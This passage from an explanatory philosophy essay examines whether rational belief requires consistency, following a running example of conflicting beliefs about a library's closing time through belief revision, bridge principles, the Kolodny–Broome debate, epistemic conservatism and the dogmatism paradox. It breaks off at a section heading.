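# Should a rational agent avoid beliefs that conflict? Consistency, undecided questions and suspended judgement

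## Belief, conflict and suspended judgement

One of the oldest demands in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and rational belief, is that a rational person's beliefs be consistent. Beliefs are consistent if all of them could be true at once. Two beliefs that contradict each other cannot both be true, so many philosophers conclude that nobody should hold both. Others accept that the two cannot both be true but dispute this conclusion, at least for some collections of beliefs.

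Suppose Ruth believes that her local library closes at six on Fridays (p). She then sees a notice on the door that gives the Friday closing time as five (q). The library closes only once a day, so she realises that p and q cannot both be true. She can reject q and keep p, perhaps because the notice looks old. She can give up p and believe q. She can suspend judgement on both until she has asked a librarian. Or she can believe both p and q despite the conflict.

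All four responses appear in the theory of belief revision, the formal study of how a body of beliefs changes when new information arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that in the standard models, Ruth always accepts the new claim q and removes any beliefs that conflict with it. Other models allow for semi-revision, in which she accepts q only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts, and otherwise rejects it. Believing neither and believing both appear as intermediate stages in replacing p with q. If Ruth drops p before she adds q, she temporarily believes neither. If she adds q first, she believes both until she drops p, so a person with two conflicting beliefs may be partway through changing her mind.

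Aristotle thought the fourth response impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) quotes his claim that nobody can believe "that the same thing is and is not". But Jane Friedman notes in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) that philosophers today commonly take it as a plain fact that someone can believe a proposition and its negation at the same time. She adds that such conflicts typically go unnoticed. Ruth's conflict is harder to excuse because she has noticed it.

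### Belief, credence and suspension

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* models a proposition as a set of possible worlds, each a complete specification of the features that matter in the context. Only the library's Friday closing time matters for Ruth's purposes, so each world is one closing time. The proposition p contains only the world in which the library closes at six, and q contains only the world in which it closes at five.

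Full belief in a proposition is the attitude of taking it to be true. It usually shows in behaviour, because a person who believes something will rely on it in reasoning and planning. In Konstantin Genin's example from *Full & Partial Belief*, a New Yorker who believes that the A train is running express will plan to take it to Harlem, but will try to catch the local to the Museum of Natural History. Disbelieving a proposition is usually defined as believing its negation.

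Credence measures how confident someone is of a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1, and most philosophers model it with probabilities. Ruth might have a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.25 in q, with the remaining 0.05 spread over other closing times. These credences are consistent, because the probabilities of two propositions that exclude each other can take any values that add up to no more than 1. She has the kind of conflict described above only when she takes both p and q to be true. Some doubt that numbers can always represent credences. According to Genin, the economist John Maynard Keynes proposed that people can sometimes only rank their degrees of belief, and that some pairs cannot be compared at all.

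Philosophers disagree about how full belief relates to credence. One simple proposal is that full belief is the highest possible credence, and another is that it is any credence above some threshold. The question is complicated by strong empirical evidence, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people switch easily between fully believing a proposition and assigning it a degree of uncertainty but do not do both at once.

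On a common formal definition, a person suspends judgement on a proposition when she believes neither it nor its negation. This is convenient for logicians, but it counts too much as suspension. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, points out that cavemen would then have suspended judgement about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson. The problem also arises with propositions that people understand, such as that Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967. Most people neither believe nor disbelieve this, but until someone mentions it they have not suspended judgement on it either, because the question has never come up.

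Suspending judgement involves having considered a question and being neutral between its answers. Friedman describes it informally as the "maybe" or "I can't say" option. Philosophers disagree about whether this neutrality is an attitude in its own right and what it takes to be in it. The object of suspension is most naturally a question, since English speakers suspend judgement about whether the library closes at six, never "that" it does. Ruth can also suspend judgement about when the library closes, a wider question with many possible answers. But she has presumably never wondered whether the number of windows in the reading room is even, so she has no view on that question, not even a neutral one.

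### Inconsistent sets

A set of propositions is inconsistent when they cannot all be true, that is, when no possible world belongs to every proposition in the set. The simplest case is pairwise inconsistency, where two beliefs exclude each other, as Ruth's would if she believed both p and q. A larger set can be inconsistent even when every two of its members are compatible, which makes the inconsistency harder to see.

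In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, someone is looking for Ann. The searcher believes that Ann is in the museum or at the concert, but disbelieves that she is in the museum and disbelieves that she is at the concert. The table shows which of these three beliefs are true for each place Ann might be.

| Where Ann is | "Ann is in the museum or at the concert" | "Ann is not in the museum" | "Ann is not at the concert" |
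|---|---|---|---|
| In the museum | true | false | true |
| At the concert | true | true | false |
| Somewhere else | false | true | true |

For any two columns, some row has "true" in both. If Ann is at home, for instance, she is neither in the museum nor at the concert. But no row has "true" in all three. Someone who checked these beliefs two at a time would find no conflict, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of beliefs.

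Pairs of conflicting propositions also come in two kinds, contradictories and contraries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* defines two propositions as contradictories if they cannot both be true and cannot both be false, so exactly one of them is true. Contraries cannot both be true either, but they may both be false. "This dog is black" and "This dog is white" are contraries, since the dog may be brown. In Aristotle's example, "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well" seem to cover every case, but both are false if Socrates does not exist. The contradictory of "Socrates is sick" is "Socrates is not sick", which would be true in that case.

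Ruth's p and q are contraries. If she learns that p is false, she cannot conclude that q is true, because the library may close at seven and the notice may also be wrong. The contradictory of p is only that the library does not close at six on Fridays. The difference also matters for suspended judgement, because someone undecided between contraries cannot be sure, as she could with contradictories, that one of the two is true.

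### What the truism leaves open

A set of beliefs is consistent if there is at least one possible world in which they are all true. If they are all true, the actual world is such a world, so an inconsistent set contains at least one false belief. Nobody in the debate over rational consistency needs to deny this, and the philosopher Clayton Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, counts it among the true but uninteresting consistency principles. Beliefs that all amount to knowledge are also consistent, because a belief amounts to knowledge only if it is true.

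A rational belief can be false. If the notice on the library door is a misprint, Ruth may still have had good reason to believe it. So the fact that true beliefs are always consistent with each other does not show that rational beliefs must be, and that claim needs a separate argument. Littlejohn thinks no such argument succeeds, and that a person can rationally believe a set of propositions she knows to be inconsistent.

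The truism also implies little about how much error a set of beliefs contains. An inconsistent set can be almost entirely correct, because "at least one" may be only one among very many. In each row of the table about Ann, two of the three beliefs are true. A consistent set may also be entirely wrong. If Ruth believed that the library closes at three on Fridays and that it lends out skis, her beliefs would be consistent, but both could be false.

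Nor does it follow from the truism which belief is to blame. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, imagines a database that contains four pieces of information: all European swans are white; the bird in the trap is a swan; the bird comes from Sweden; Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, and the bird turns out to be black. Adding this fact makes the database inconsistent. Retracting any one of the four older entries would repair it, and from a logical point of view each retraction is as good as the others. (Someone who distrusted the report of the bird's colour would have a fifth candidate.)

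Even after choosing which belief to give up, an agent must decide which of that belief's weaker consequences to keep. An agent who gives up the claim that all European swans are white, for example, could still believe that all of them except the one in the trap are white. Gärdenfors concludes that logic alone cannot settle the choice, and that the agent also needs something like a ranking of beliefs by importance or a policy of losing as little information as possible.

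Knowing that one belief in a set is false does not settle whether any of them must be given up now. In *Is it ever rational to hold inconsistent beliefs?*, Martin Smith agrees that people who notice an inconsistency usually try to remedy it by giving up some or all of the beliefs involved, but he argues that tolerating it can sometimes be rational. Giving up all the beliefs may mean abandoning many that are well supported, and giving up only a few would be arbitrary without a way to tell which are false.

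These drawbacks are greatest in large sets of beliefs, such as those of an author who believes every statement in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. They are small for Ruth, who has two beliefs to worry about and can have a librarian settle the matter in a minute, so her case gives little support to tolerance.

### Conflict and independence

Most claims that a person comes across do not conflict with anything she believes. Suppose Ruth wonders whether the library owns a certain atlas, and her beliefs imply neither that it does nor that it doesn't. The claim that it does is then independent of her beliefs. A person can consistently add a claim to her beliefs if and only if they do not imply its negation. Ruth can therefore consistently add either that the library owns the atlas or that it doesn't, but not both, since the two claims contradict each other. She can also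 add neither and leave the question open.

A person who accepts a claim that conflicts with her beliefs has to give up at least one of them to stay consistent. If the claim is independent of her beliefs, she can add it, along with whatever now follows, without removing anything. Belief revision theorists call this expansion. Beliefs normally leave some claims undecided in this way. Gärdenfors describes a set of beliefs as a partial description of the world, and says that for at least some sentences it generally contains neither the sentence nor its negation.

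Two claims can each be independent of a person's beliefs and still exclude one another. Ruth can consistently add the belief that the atlas is on the first floor, or the belief that the library's only copy is on the second, but not both. Independence is also a purely logical relation, so it does not mean that the evidence is evenly balanced. If Ruth knows that the library is large and has a famous map room, she has some reason to expect the atlas there, even though her beliefs do not guarantee it. She could consistently believe that the atlas is missing, but her evidence gives her no reason to.

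Mathematics has a strict version of the same relation. A sentence is independent of a set of axioms if they neither prove nor refute it. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Outside mathematics, the evidence may leave a question undecided. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, which probabilities describe it or how to value the possible outcomes. In such cases nobody can justify a single model or probability distribution, so even moving from belief to credence may not give a well-founded answer.

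When beliefs conflict, philosophers disagree about whether the fact that they cannot all be true is a reason not to believe them all, whether large collections of well-supported beliefs are exceptions, and when a person should distrust new information instead of her old beliefs. They also disagree about how much consistency anyone can demand of people who cannot check everything they believe. When axioms or evidence leave a question open, they disagree about whether a person may take a side anyway, and what she loses by suspending judgement.

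## From "they cannot both be true" to "do not believe both"

The truism that contradictory beliefs cannot both be true is a fact about the beliefs. The conclusion that nobody should hold both is a claim about what people ought to do. An argument from one to the other needs at least two more premises, one about when a belief is correct and one about what people ought to do with beliefs that cannot all be correct:

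1. A proposition and its negation are never both true.
2. A belief is correct only if it is true.
3. People ought not to hold beliefs that cannot all be correct.

Suppose Ruth believes both that the library closes at six on Fridays (p) and that it does not (not-p). By premise 1, at most one of these propositions is true. By premise 2, at most one of her beliefs is correct, and by premise 3 she ought not to hold both.

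The argument also covers larger inconsistent sets, since premises 2 and 3 apply to a thousand jointly inconsistent beliefs just as they do to two. Critics who accept the argument for pairs but not for large sets need to reject one of these premises or read it more narrowly.

### Could a contradiction be true?

Premise 1 looks the safest of the three, but a few philosophers reject it. They are called dialetheists, and the best known is Graham Priest. His main example is the liar sentence, which is about its own truth:

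L: L is not true.

The argument relies on the seemingly trivial principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes them. "Snow is white", for example, is true if and only if snow is white. Suppose that L is true. Then things are as L describes them, so L is not true. Now suppose that L is not true. That is how L describes things, so L is true. Each supposition leads to the other, and one of them must hold, so L is both true and not true. Most philosophers conclude that this reasoning contains a mistake, but Priest thinks there is none and accepts the result.

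Classing L as neither true nor false, like a question or a command, does not avoid the contradiction. L would then not be true, and since L means that L is not true, it would be true after all.

The classical reply, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, restricts the principle about truth. In Tarski's approach no language contains a word for truth in that same language. Sentences about libraries belong to a first language, sentences about which of those are true belong to a second, and so on upwards. Nobody can then formulate L, because L would have to belong to the very language whose truths it describes. Dialetheists object that English seems to have a single word "true", which speakers apply to English sentences all the time. Defenders of classical logic answer that restricting one principle about truth is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a contradiction, from which every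 other sentence follows in classical logic. (Priest uses a logic that blocks this inference.)

The dispute has little effect on Ruth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if there are true contradictions, a person ought to have inconsistent beliefs in some special cases. But Priest's argument depends on peculiar features of L, and a proposition about a library's closing time has none of them. A defender of premise 1 can restrict it to propositions free of such paradoxes and still cover nearly everything people believe.

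### What makes a belief correct

Premise 2 has a long history. MacFarlane (2017) explains in *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?* that the logician Gottlob Frege held that laws of logic describe what is the case, as laws of physics do, but that rules for thinking follow from them. The fundamental rule is "Don't judge what isn't true!" Every object is identical with itself, so the judgement that some object is not could never be true, and nobody should make it. The same reasoning applies to the judgement that the library both does and doesn't close at six.

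MacFarlane points out that this does not make logic special. Biologists classify rattlesnakes as poisonous, and people ought to take care with poisonous snakes, so they ought to take care with rattlesnakes. The "ought" comes from the rule about poisonous snakes, and biology supplies only the fact that rattlesnakes are poisonous. In Frege's derivation, the "ought" likewise comes from the rule about judgement, so the case for consistency depends on how good that rule is.

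Under a stronger version of the rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the truth norm, a person who considers a proposition ought to believe it if and only if it is true. The norm appears to prove quickly that beliefs ought to be consistent, since anyone with inconsistent beliefs has at least one false belief and so violates it at least once. But it also has an awkward consequence. Suppose that the library does close at six, and that Ruth has considered the question. The table shows how many times she violates the norm with each combination of beliefs about p and not-p.

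| What Ruth believes | Falsehoods she believes | Truths she fails to believe | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both p and not-p | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only not-p | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If Ruth holds both beliefs and then gives up the true one, she becomes consistent but goes from one violation to two. Suspending judgement on both propositions also guarantees one violation, because one of them is true and she fails to believe it. So if believing both is wrong because it guarantees a violation, suspending judgement is just as bad. One response is to count believing a falsehood as worse than missing a truth, which is where arguments from accuracy begin. Another is to rely only on premise 2, which makes truth necessary for a correct belief but does not require anyone to believe every truth she considers.

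Even so, it would be odd to blame Ruth for an incorrect belief that she took from a misprinted notice. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, separates three jobs that a norm can do:

- A directive guides a person in deciding what to do or believe.
- An evaluation sets a standard for whether an act or a belief is correct.
- An appraisal is a basis for praising or blaming the person.

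Steinberger illustrates the difference with a man who lends his bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down. The friend dies in an accident on the way to work. A utilitarian who judges acts by their actual consequences will evaluate the loan as wrong, but she need not blame the lender, who could not have foreseen the accident. For the same reason, the principle "do whatever produces the most happiness" would have been useless to him as a directive.

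Premise 2 is most plausible as an evaluation. Ruth cannot use it as a directive, because she can learn the truth about closing times only from evidence such as notices and librarians. But if "correct" is only evaluative, the "ought" in premise 3 may be too. Many philosophers who defend a norm of consistency accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they mean that someone with inconsistent beliefs is less than perfectly rational, and they do not use the norm to assign blame or give her reasons. "Do not believe both" sounds like advice, however, and deriving advice from a logical fact requires an account of how logic bears on reasoning.

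### Harman's gap between logic and reasoning

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that there may be no such account. Steinberger (2017), in *Consequence and normative guidance*, traces Harman's scepticism to a distinction between two subjects. Logic concerns relations between propositions, such as whether one follows from others. These relations do not change and do not depend on anyone's psychology. A theory of reasoning concerns how people should form, keep and abandon beliefs, which are events and states in a mind. Harman thinks that logic seems to govern reasoning only because people confuse the two subjects. Once they are separated, anyone who wants to derive rules of reasoning from logic has to explain how the two are connected.

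The two most obvious attempts are these:

- Implication: if a person's beliefs logically imply a proposition, she ought to believe it.
- Consistency: a person ought to avoid having logically inconsistent beliefs.

The first leads to the second if two assumptions hold: that nobody ought both to believe and to disbelieve the same proposition, and that disbelieving a proposition amounts to believing its negation. Suppose someone has an inconsistent set of n beliefs. Since they cannot all be true, all but the last together imply the negation of the last. By the implication principle, she ought to believe that negation, and so to disbelieve something she already believes.

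Harman's objections are strongest against the implication principle. Suppose Ruth believes that the library closes at six, and that if it closes at six then its lights are on at half past five. Her beliefs imply that the lights are on at half past five. If she walks past at that time and finds the building dark, she should give up one of those beliefs rather than conclude that the lights are on.

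The objection from clutter is that many conclusions that follow from a person's beliefs are useless. As Steinberger notes, the belief that Vienna is the capital of Austria implies that Vienna is the capital of Austria or Stalin was a lizard. It also implies infinitely many other propositions of no interest. People have limited time and memory, and it would be irrational to use them to draw such conclusions.

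Another objection is that nobody can follow the implication principle. Someone who believes the standard axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including any whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do, nobody has this obligation.

Clutter is not a direct objection to consistency, because a person can avoid inconsistent beliefs without forming any new ones. But Harman makes the related point that even when someone could find and repair a minor inconsistency, it may be more reasonable for her to spend her time on something else. The objection from limited ability does apply directly, since an inconsistency among many beliefs can be too hard for any human to detect.

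Neither point excuses someone who notices that they believe both p and not-p. Ruth needs no long proof to see the conflict, and she can give up one of the beliefs immediately. Harman's objections therefore leave open a weaker principle that applies to obvious conflicts, even if nobody can satisfy a general demand for consistency.

### Bridge principles

MacFarlane calls a principle that would close Harman's gap a bridge principle. It links a fact about what follows from what to a claim about what a person ought to believe. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia, the general form is:

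If A₁, …, Aₙ logically imply C, then N(α(A₁), …, α(Aₙ), β(C)).

Here α and β stand for attitudes, such as belief or disbelief, towards the premises and the conclusion, and N stands for some norm that connects them. MacFarlane varies the form in three ways, which together give eighteen principles (3 × 2 × 3). The norm can be an obligation, a permission or merely a reason that other reasons may outweigh. It can concern believing the conclusion or only not disbelieving it. The "ought" (or "may", or "has reason to") can apply to the attitude to the conclusion alone, to the whole conditional, or separately to the attitudes to the premises and the conclusion.

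The simple implication principle is one of the eighteen, and a demanding one. A weaker candidate is that if some propositions imply C, a person ought not to believe all of them while disbelieving C. She can comply without forming any opinion about C, so the principle creates no clutter. It also rules out contradictory beliefs. Every proposition implies itself, so the principle forbids believing p while disbelieving p. If disbelieving p is believing not-p, Ruth ought not to believe both p and not-p.

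One can also limit a principle to implications the person knows about, which solves the problem of the theorem with the enormous proof. MacFarlane worries that a person would then have fewer obligations the less logic she knew, which would be strange because people learn logic to find out how they ought to revise their beliefs.

Steinberger thinks that both sides are right, but about different norms. A directive can rely only on implications that hold as far as the person can tell, so a directive that ignores her limited abilities is open to objection. An evaluation sets a standard that people may be unable to reach, so the same objection doesn't apply to it. MacFarlane's worry applies to evaluations, which should not become laxer for the ignorant, but not to directives. Appraisals vary with the context, so a teacher may fault a logic student for missing a step that the course has covered,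 but not for missing one that it hasn't reached.

Steinberger thinks Harman was asking for directives, while several of his critics were defending principles of evaluation. On that reading, the critics are right that a person with a deeply buried inconsistency falls short of a logical ideal, and Harman is right that the person has received no usable advice. The two kinds of norm coincide for Ruth's pair because she can see the conflict.

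### Narrow and wide scope

A norm against contradictory beliefs can take two forms, which differ in how much of the sentence the "ought" governs:

- Narrow scope: if a person believes p, then she ought not to believe not-p.
- Wide scope: a person ought not to (believe p and believe not-p).

Suppose Ruth believes the library closes at six only because a neighbour once guessed that it did. Then a librarian who works there tells her it does not. The two norms have different implications before and after she believes the librarian.

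| Ruth's beliefs | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| She believes p and is considering not-p | She ought not to believe not-p | She ought not to add not-p while keeping p |
| She believes both | She ought not to believe not-p, and she ought not to believe p | She ought to give up at least one |

In the first row, the narrow norm would require Ruth to reject what the librarian tells her just because she already believes the neighbour. A belief with almost no support would make it wrong to accept a well-supported one. John Broome raised a similar objection to the implication principle. Every proposition implies itself, so the principle would oblige people to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they formed the belief.

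In the second row, the narrow norm applies twice, once starting from p and once from not-p, so she ought to give up both beliefs. She would then discard the librarian's information along with the neighbour's guess, although her evidence clearly favours the librarian.

The wide norm avoids both results. Ruth can comply by giving up p, giving up not-p or suspending judgement. In *Coherence*, Worsnip explains that philosophers usually state such requirements with wide scope because revising either of two clashing attitudes removes the clash. Which one a person should revise depends on her reasons.

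But this neutrality makes the wide norm a poor guide on its own, because Ruth would satisfy it just as well by keeping the neighbour's guess and ignoring the librarian. She must look at her evidence to reach the right answer, and once she has done that, it is unclear what the norm adds.

### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny proposes that there is no requirement to be consistent as such, and that Ruth violates only a norm about evidence. Roughly, people have reason to believe a proposition only if their evidence indicates it or makes it likely. Evidence never makes both p and not-p likely, so someone who believes both has at least one belief that her evidence doesn't support. That belief would be just as unsupported if she held it alone.

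Suppose the evidence supports p, and Ruth restores consistency by giving up p and keeping not-p. On Kolodny's view she has gained nothing, since she has kept the unsupported belief and lost the supported one. He would call valuing her consistency anyway a "fetish" for "psychic tidiness".

Kolodny can also explain why contradictory beliefs seem worse than an ordinary mistake. Someone who trusts a misleading notice may have no sign that anything is wrong, but someone who believes both p and not-p can work out, without examining any evidence, that at least one of her beliefs lacks sufficient support. The inconsistency matters because it indicates this fault. Logic still matters on this account, but only indirectly, through the evidence, since any evidence that the library closes at five is also evidence that it doesn't close at six.

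Broome replies that Kolodny assumes there are no cases in which a person's evidence permits her to believe p and also permits her to believe not-p. But a detective's evidence might be so mixed that she could reasonably conclude either that the butler is guilty or that he is not. If she believes both, neither belief on its own violates a norm about evidence, yet the combination seems irrational, and a requirement of consistency would explain why.

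The strength of this reply depends on whether such cases exist. Kolodny could answer that the detective should suspend judgement if the evidence favours neither conclusion, so both of her beliefs are unjustified. Someone who thinks that evidence never permits two opposite beliefs will accept that answer, but anyone who thinks that reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence has a reason to keep consistency as a separate requirement.

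Worsnip defends such requirements by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to one's reasons, and structural rationality is having attitudes that fit together. In his example, believing that the cat has muddy paws and that it has not been outside looks odd, but would be sensible if the cat had been playing in a tub of mud indoors. Believing both p and not-p, however, involves a clash whatever p is and whatever the person's circumstances. Anyone can recognise this second clash without knowing anything about the evidence, which suggests that it is not a clash with the evidence.

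Kolodny can answer this too. If contradictory beliefs always include an unsupported one, a critic who knows only that Ruth believes both can infer that at least one of those beliefs is unsupported. Settling the matter requires a case in which someone responds correctly to all her evidence and is still incoherent.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Worsnip argued in 2015 that misleading evidence about one's own evidence can produce such cases. Suppose a doctor correctly infers from test results that a patient has an illness. A trusted colleague then tells her, wrongly, that the results do not support this. The doctor now has good evidence for the diagnosis and good evidence that her evidence does not support it. If she follows the evidence on each question separately, she will believe both that the patient has the illness and that her evidence does not support this. Many philosophers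 consider that combination incoherent.

The case supports structural requirements in general more than it supports a ban on contradictions. The doctor's two beliefs could both be true, so her problem is not inconsistency and premise 3 does not apply to it. The case also does not threaten Kolodny's claim that no body of evidence supports both p and not-p. Rosa's *Coherence and Knowability* proposes that the attitudes in an incoherent combination cannot all amount to knowledge, which would explain both the doctor's case and Ruth's. Contradictory beliefs cannot both be knowledge because one of them is false. If knowing something requires evidence that supports it, the doctor's beliefs cannot both be knowledge either, because the truth of her second belief would prevent her first from being knowledge.

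### Whether consistency needs a further reason

Kolodny asks what reason anyone has to obey structural requirements, even if they exist. Daoust (2020) reports that Broome is convinced that people ought to be consistent but cannot find a satisfactory argument for it, which might suggest that no such reason exists. Nicholas Southwood, in *Vindicating the normativity of rationality*, thinks that the question rests on a mistake. He compares it with "why be moral?", which the philosopher H. A. Prichard rejected because he thought morality needs no outside justification. If rational requirements are by nature things that people ought to obey, failing to find an independent reason for obeying them should not cast doubt on them.

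Another option is to accept that rationality requires consistency but deny that anyone need have a reason to be rational. According to a review of his book *The Normativity of Rationality*, Benjamin Kiesewetter doubts that it means anything to say that rationality requires something of a person who may have no reason to do it.

Southwood's reply is persuasive only for combinations that are plainly irrational. Hardly anyone who heard Ruth insist that the library both does and does not close at six would ask for a further reason why she should stop. But asking for a reason seems fair in the case of the author who stands by everything in her book yet expects it to contain a mistake.

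### Two beliefs and a thousand

Some explanations of incoherence apply equally to Ruth and the author. In *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, Fullhart and Martinez (2023) say that a belief fits the world if it is true, and an intention fits if the person carries it out. A set of attitudes is coherent, roughly, if there is a logically possible world in which the person has those attitudes and all of them fit. Believing p and not-p fails this test, and so does intending to visit the library while believing that one won't. But any inconsistent set of beliefs also fails, however large it is. The account is a systematic version of premise 3 and applies to the same cases. Rosa's explanation also covers both Ruth and the author.

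Worsnip's test in *What is (In)coherence?* distinguishes the cases. On his account, attitudes are incoherent if part of having them is tending to give up at least one when fully aware of having them all. If Ruth calmly said that she believed both p and not-p, and felt no pressure to change her mind, a listener would doubt that she really believed both. The author, however, can openly acknowledge her situation and feel no such pressure without anyone doubting that she means what she wrote.

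Fullhart and Martinez agree that this tendency is a useful sign of incoherence, but object that it does not explain what incoherence is. People drop one of two contradictory beliefs because they realise that both cannot be true, not through mere association, as when snow reminds someone of Christmas. This is a good objection to Worsnip's account as a definition. But the author also realises that her beliefs cannot all be true, and she keeps them. This raises the question of why the realisation seems to be enough to make a person give up a belief when there are two, but not when there are a thousand.

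A bridge principle for credences, proposed by the philosopher Hartry Field, helps to explain the difference. If A₁, …, Aₙ imply C, then a person's credences (cr) ought to satisfy

cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (n − 1).

An inconsistent set implies a contradiction, in which a person's credence should normally be 0. Putting 0 in place of cr(C) gives

cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) ≤ n − 1.

For two beliefs, the total credence can be no more than 1. If Ruth's credence in p is above 0.5, her credence in not-p must be below 0.5, so she cannot reasonably think both likely. For the three beliefs about where Ann is, the limit is 2, which allows a credence of two thirds in each. For a thousand beliefs, the limit is 999, which allows a credence of 0.999 in each.

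Kolodny's explanation therefore works for Ruth but not for the author. Evidence that makes p likely makes not-p unlikely, so a person who believes only what is likely will never believe both. But evidence can make each of a thousand propositions very likely even though they cannot all be true, and someone who then believes them all may violate no norm about evidence. Anyone who thinks she should still give some of them up needs a requirement of consistency that does not depend on evidence. Broome believes there is such a requirement but has not found a satisfactory argument for it.

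The case against believing both p and not-p is strong because it does not depend on this dispute. Kolodny, who rejects consistency as a separate requirement, and Worsnip, who defends structural requirements, both think Ruth has gone wrong. The argument supports a weaker verdict against large inconsistent sets. Someone with such a set falls short of the ideal of having only true beliefs, but so does anyone with a single false belief, and falling short of that ideal does not by itself make it irrational to keep the set.

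## When new information contradicts a standing belief

Ruth should not believe both that the library closes at six on Fridays and that it closes at five, but this does not settle which belief she should give up. She first believed that it closes at six. Some philosophers think that a belief deserves some protection just because a person already holds it, a view known as epistemic conservatism. Others think that only the evidence counts, and that it makes no difference which belief Ruth held first.

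### Conservatism about belief

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* separates three theses that share the name:

- Perseverance conservatism: a person is justified in continuing to hold a belief as long as she has no special reason to give it up.
- Differential conservatism: a person is justified in keeping a belief even after she learns of a rival that the evidence supports equally well.
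- Generation conservatism: holding a belief gives it some measure of justification.

Perseverance conservatism has the best defence, Gilbert Harman's argument from the limits of memory. People forget the evidence for most of what they believe. If they could keep only the beliefs they remembered a reason for, they would have to abandon most of their knowledge of history and geography, or spend their lives looking it up again. Reopening every question takes a lot of time and effort, and a person who dropped all her beliefs at once would have nothing left to test new ones against.

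McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, supports the thesis with an example. Suppose you once came to believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because your six-year-old son told you. The belief is false, and you should have doubted him. Years later you still hold it but have forgotten where it came from, and all you otherwise remember is that Rome and Carthage fought three wars. McGrath thinks you are now rational to keep the belief, because from your present perspective it looks just like the rest of your historical knowledge. You would have no more reason to drop it than to drop the belief that there were three wars.

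The obvious objection is that saving effort may be a good practical reason not to reopen a question, but it does not make the existing answer more likely to be true. Holding a belief is not evidence for it either. David Christensen imagines flipping a coin that lands out of sight and deciding to believe that it came up tails. Generation conservatism seems to imply that this belief is justified as soon as he forms it. It also seems to let people who already have some evidence for a claim strengthen their case simply by believing it.

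Christensen contrasts the coin with his belief that India has more people than the United States. He has forgotten the source of that belief too, but he knows that he usually gets such facts from reliable sources and that nobody has contradicted him. These background beliefs are evidence, and he has nothing like them for the coin. McGrath instead says that a belief loses its protection if the person could easily work out, from what she already has in mind, that she formed it badly. The coin-flipper can do this because he remembers that he had no reason to choose tails, but you no longer remember the remark from your son that led to your belief about Hannibal.

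On either account, a belief deserves trust mainly because people usually form beliefs for decent reasons, even if they later forget them. This makes it sensible for Ruth to keep her belief when nothing contradicts it, but helps her very little once she has read the notice, which is a special reason to reconsider. Kevin McCain's modified version of conservatism does not even let an existing belief break a tie. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCain holds that a belief loses its justification if the reasons for and against it are equally good and its negation fits the person's other beliefs at least as well.

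### The dogmatism paradox

Saul Kripke found an argument that seems to give present beliefs far more protection than this, provided they amount to knowledge. He presented it in a lecture in 1972, and Harman published a version the next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with Roy Sorensen's example of a driver who knows that his car is in the parking lot. His reliable colleague Doug then reports that he saw a tow truck take away a car just like it. The argument runs as follows:

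1. The driver knows that his car is in the lot.
2. He knows that if his car is in the lot, any evidence that it isn't is misleading, because it points to a false conclusion.
3. So he knows that any evidence that his car isn't in the lot is misleading.
4. A person may disregard evidence that she knows to be misleading.
5. So the driver may disregard Doug's report, and any other evidence that his car is gone.

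The conclusion is absurd, because the driver could also dismiss a phone call from the towing company, and then the sight of his empty parking space.

Harman replies that the argument leaves out the fact that "getting that further evidence can change what I know". Steps 1 to 3 describe what the driver knows before Doug speaks. To disregard the report, the driver would have to know that it is misleading after he has heard it, and by then he no longer knows that his car is in the lot. He still knows the conditional in step 2, but he can no longer use it to conclude that the report is misleading. The mistake is therefore in the move to step 5, which relies on what he knew before he heard the report.

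Some numbers make the change easier to see. Suppose the driver's credence that his car is in the lot is 0.99. If it has gone, there is a 0.9 chance that Doug will report a tow, and if it is still there, the chance is 0.001. Now take the claim "either Doug will not report a tow, or his report will be misleading". It is false only if the car has gone and Doug reports it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The driver can therefore be 99.1% confident of the claim. But once Doug has made his report, the probability that the car is still there is

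(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.10.

The driver is now only 10% confident that the report is misleading. He was confident of the claim beforehand almost entirely because he did not expect Doug to report anything.

Philosophers call new information of this kind a defeater, because it removes a belief's justification. Genin describes John Pollock's distinction between two kinds. A rebutting defeater, such as Doug's report, is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater undermines the person's reason for the belief. If a wall looks red and you then notice a red lamp above it, you can no longer rely on how the wall looks, although the lamp doesn't show that it is some other colour. Schultheis (2018) argues in *Belief and Evidence* that conflicting evidence, such as two doctors' contradictory diagnoses, can remove a person's entitlement to believe something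 without making it any less likely.

### Resolving in advance to ignore evidence

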